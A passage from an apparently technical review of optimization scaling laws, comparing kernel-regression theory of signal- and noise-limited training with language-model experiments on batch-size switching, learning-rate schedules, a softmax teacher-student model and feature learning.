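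The strongest hint of signal-limited behaviour comes from language models. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with a billion parameters on about 0.4 trillion tokens (word fragments). Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One run used small batches throughout, another used only large batches, and two switched from small to large, one after 9,500 steps and the other after 38,000. After each switch, the loss quickly caught up with that of the large-batch run, as predicted.

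They repeated the comparison on mixture-of-experts and dense models with 50 million to 1.1 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. At equal amounts of data, switching the batch size late consistently beat switching it early or keeping it constant. Switching late is also the best choice for signal-limited tasks in the theory for a constant learning rate.

But a late switch can also help on a noise-limited task when the budget is small or the batch size exceeds the critical size. So language models seem to behave as if signal-limited at these budgets and batch sizes, which is a weaker claim than s < 1 − 1/q.

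The time needed to catch up could be more informative, because in kernel regression it grows as a power of the time before the switch, with an exponent below 1 only for signal-limited tasks. The later switch came after four times as many steps as the earlier one, so if catching up took much less than four times as long, the exponent would be well below 1.

### Fitting whole loss curves

In 2025, Li and colleagues also fitted a functional scaling law, with its exponents and constants left free, to the loss curves of dense and mixture-of-experts language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues extended the tests to SignSGD, using a dense model with 0.1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens.

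Their formula has seven free parameters: the loss floor, and a size, a time offset and an exponent for each of the signal and noise terms. They fitted all seven to the loss curves from two schedules, then predicted the curve for a third. The predictions were accurate for both SignSGD and Adam, an optimizer that divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size.

The test is narrower than it sounds, because it mainly checks whether the fit can predict the effect of a new kind of decay after a familiar plateau. The two fitted schedules were a cosine decay and a schedule that held the learning rate constant after warmup until 80% of the run, then lowered it in two steps. The third schedule, WSD, has the same warmup and plateau as the second but falls linearly to zero over the last fifth of the run.

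In a second test, Wang and colleagues fitted runs with batches of 64 and 128 sequences and predicted the run with 256. For both optimizers, the predictions were good when intrinsic time grew with the square root of the batch size, as the theory of SignSGD requires, and less good with the original law for SGD. If Adam does follow the SignSGD law, its boundary between the two regimes is s = 1/2 − 1/q, and many tasks that are signal-limited for SGD would be noise-limited for Adam.

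Successful predictions support the form of the law but don't establish which regime a task is in. A task is signal-limited when the signal exponent is smaller than the forgetting exponent minus 1, but a fit may not determine these exponents well, because several combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same curve. A higher loss floor can offset a larger signal exponent, and the forgetting exponent affects the curve mainly where the learning rate changes. Even exact exponents would describe only the limit of large budgets, and which error is larger at the end of a particular run also depends on the fitted sizes.

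Another result shows that such estimates are hard to combine. Luo and colleagues (2025), whose work Li and colleagues discuss, numerically calculated the best schedule under a similar law fitted to language-model training. It had a long plateau followed by a decay of roughly (1 − x)^1.5. Setting the theoretical exponent 2q − 1 equal to 1.5 gives an effective q of 1.25 and a boundary at 0.2, so a signal-limited task with this q would have a data-scaling exponent below 0.2. Fits to language models put that exponent between 0.28 and 0.37, so the task should be noise-limited, but then the theory's best schedule has no plateau. A limit on the peak learning rate could explain the plateau at a finite budget, or exponents from kernel regression may not carry over this directly.

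### A rival explanation for an exponent of one third

In kernel theory, the exponent can be one third in either regime: it is one third on a signal-limited task if s = 1/3, and on a noise-limited task if sq = 1/2. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) proposes an explanation for this exponent that does not require a power law in the data.

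The model, called the "student", is a single layer that imitates the last layer of a language model. It maps 32 inputs to scores for 128 classes, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. A fixed "teacher" layer with random weights labels each input with its highest-scoring class. The student trains on fresh samples with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The labels have no noise, but no finite weights reach zero loss, because larger weights can always make the student's predictions more confident.

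Suppose the student already points in the right direction, and let w be the overall size of its weights. The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. Only inputs within a distance of about 1/w from a boundary between classes still have an appreciable loss. If inputs are spread evenly near the boundaries, the average loss is proportional to 1/w.
2. The slope of the loss with respect to w is therefore proportional to 1/w², so SGD increases w at that speed.
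3. It follows that w³ grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the loss falls as the number of steps to the power −1/3.

Gradient noise adds a second part to the loss by turning the student away from the teacher's direction. The two parts fell with measured exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 under SGD, and 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam. A higher learning rate reduces the first part and increases the second, so the best rate balances them. The exponent of the balanced loss is (2 × first exponent + second exponent)/3, which is about 0.34 for SGD and 0.35 for Adam.

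The experiments covered seven optimizers, with 16 learning rates and eight batch sizes for each. The next table gives the data-scaling exponents for three of the optimizers, with the learning rate tuned in every column.

| Optimizer | Batch size fixed | Batch size tuned as well |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.337 (batches of 256) | 0.341 |
| Adam | 0.339 (batches of 64) | 0.341 |
| SignGD | 0.188 (64), 0.280 (256) | 0.315 |

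The other four optimizers had exponents of 0.332 to 0.337. With 64 samples per batch, SignGD (SignSGD with momentum) had an exponent of only 0.08 over the last tenfold increase in data, because it needs the batch size tuned as well.

The results for SGD alone resemble those of a signal-limited kernel problem with s = 1/3, both in their slope and in their best learning rate, which is practically independent of the budget (the measured power is −0.013). But here the best rate is not at a stability ceiling. None of the runs used to study schedules diverged, even far above the best rate. The best rate also grew almost in proportion to the batch size, with a power of 0.97, whereas in a signal-limited task it would already be at its ceiling at a batch size of one.

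The two explanations also disagree about what should change the exponent.

| Change | Power-law kernel regression | Softmax model |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper input spectrum | exponent generally changes, through s and q | one third again, at larger budgets |
| SignSGD instead of SGD | higher exponent on signal-limited tasks | no higher exponent |
| Decaying instead of constant learning rate | higher exponent | lower loss, same exponent if the peak is bounded |
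| Fewer inputs near class boundaries | not part of the model | higher exponent |

The study includes tests of the softmax column. When the variances of the inputs fell as k^(−2), SGD's exponent was 0.41 over all budgets but 0.34 over the last tenfold increase in budget. With the peak learning rate limited to 2.5 times the best constant rate, cosine and WSD schedules lowered the loss by about 30 to 60% and left the exponent within 0.03 of one third. Without that limit, schedules that ended at zero gave much larger exponents, up to 0.77 for cosine decay with SGD. The last row of the table comes from a calculation showing that the exponent becomes one half if the density of inputs falls linearly to zero at the boundary.

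The exponent of one third lies within the range of 0.28 to 0.37 found for language models, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence. Other comparisons are mixed. The best learning rate for Adam fell as D^(−0.25) in the softmax model, while earlier work on language models reported D^(−0.32). The softmax model also has only one layer, no weight decay and unambiguous labels. In real text several continuations are often possible, so the best weights are finite and the power law should eventually end.

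The row on optimizers looks like the most practical place to tell the two accounts apart on a real network. The experiment would compare SGD with a sign-based method over a wide range of data budgets, tuning both the learning rate and the batch size at each budget.

### When the features change during training

Kernel theory applies to a neural network when its weights stay close to their starting values. A small change in the weights then changes the output almost linearly. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights serves as the feature map φ(x), and the corresponding kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Li and colleagues note that the network's depth and activation functions determine how fast this kernel's eigenvalues decay, and therefore q.

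In most useful networks, the gradients change during training. This is called feature learning, and it can change s and q a great deal. In the earlier example of a target with two derivatives and ten input coordinates, sq is 0.4 and the minimax exponent is 0.29. If the target depends on only one coordinate and the network learns to ignore the other nine, sq rises to 4 and the exponent to 0.8. The minimax bound still holds because it concerns the worst target in a class, and this target is unusually simple.

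Several steps of the derivation fail once the features change during training. The eigendirections rotate, so the errors along them no longer shrink independently. The sum of the learning rates no longer reliably measures training progress, because the same step has more effect when the features have grown. The largest stable learning rate can also change, because the eigenvalues change.

Bordelon and colleagues solved the case of clean labels and s below 1, where growing features raise the exponent from s to 2s/(1+s). If the same gain held with noisy labels and the noise-limited rate stayed at sq/(sq+1), the two rates would meet at s = 1 − 2/q instead of 1 − 1/q. For q = 4, the boundary would drop from 0.75 to 0.5, and a task with s = 0.6 would change from signal-limited to noise-limited. This is only a rough guess, because growing features would also affect how quickly the effect of noise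 on the network decays.

Feature learning also makes the log-log plot harder to interpret. Each point comes from a separate run, and longer runs have more time to change their features. The points may therefore have different values of s and q, and a straight line through them need not correspond to any single pair of values.

A researcher could check this by saving the network at several stages of training, computing the tangent kernel at each stage and estimating s and q from it. Training a linear model with SGD on each set of frozen features would then show whether those exponents predict the slope correctly. If the linear models improved more slowly with data than the full network, the difference would measure how much of the network's exponent comes from learning features.
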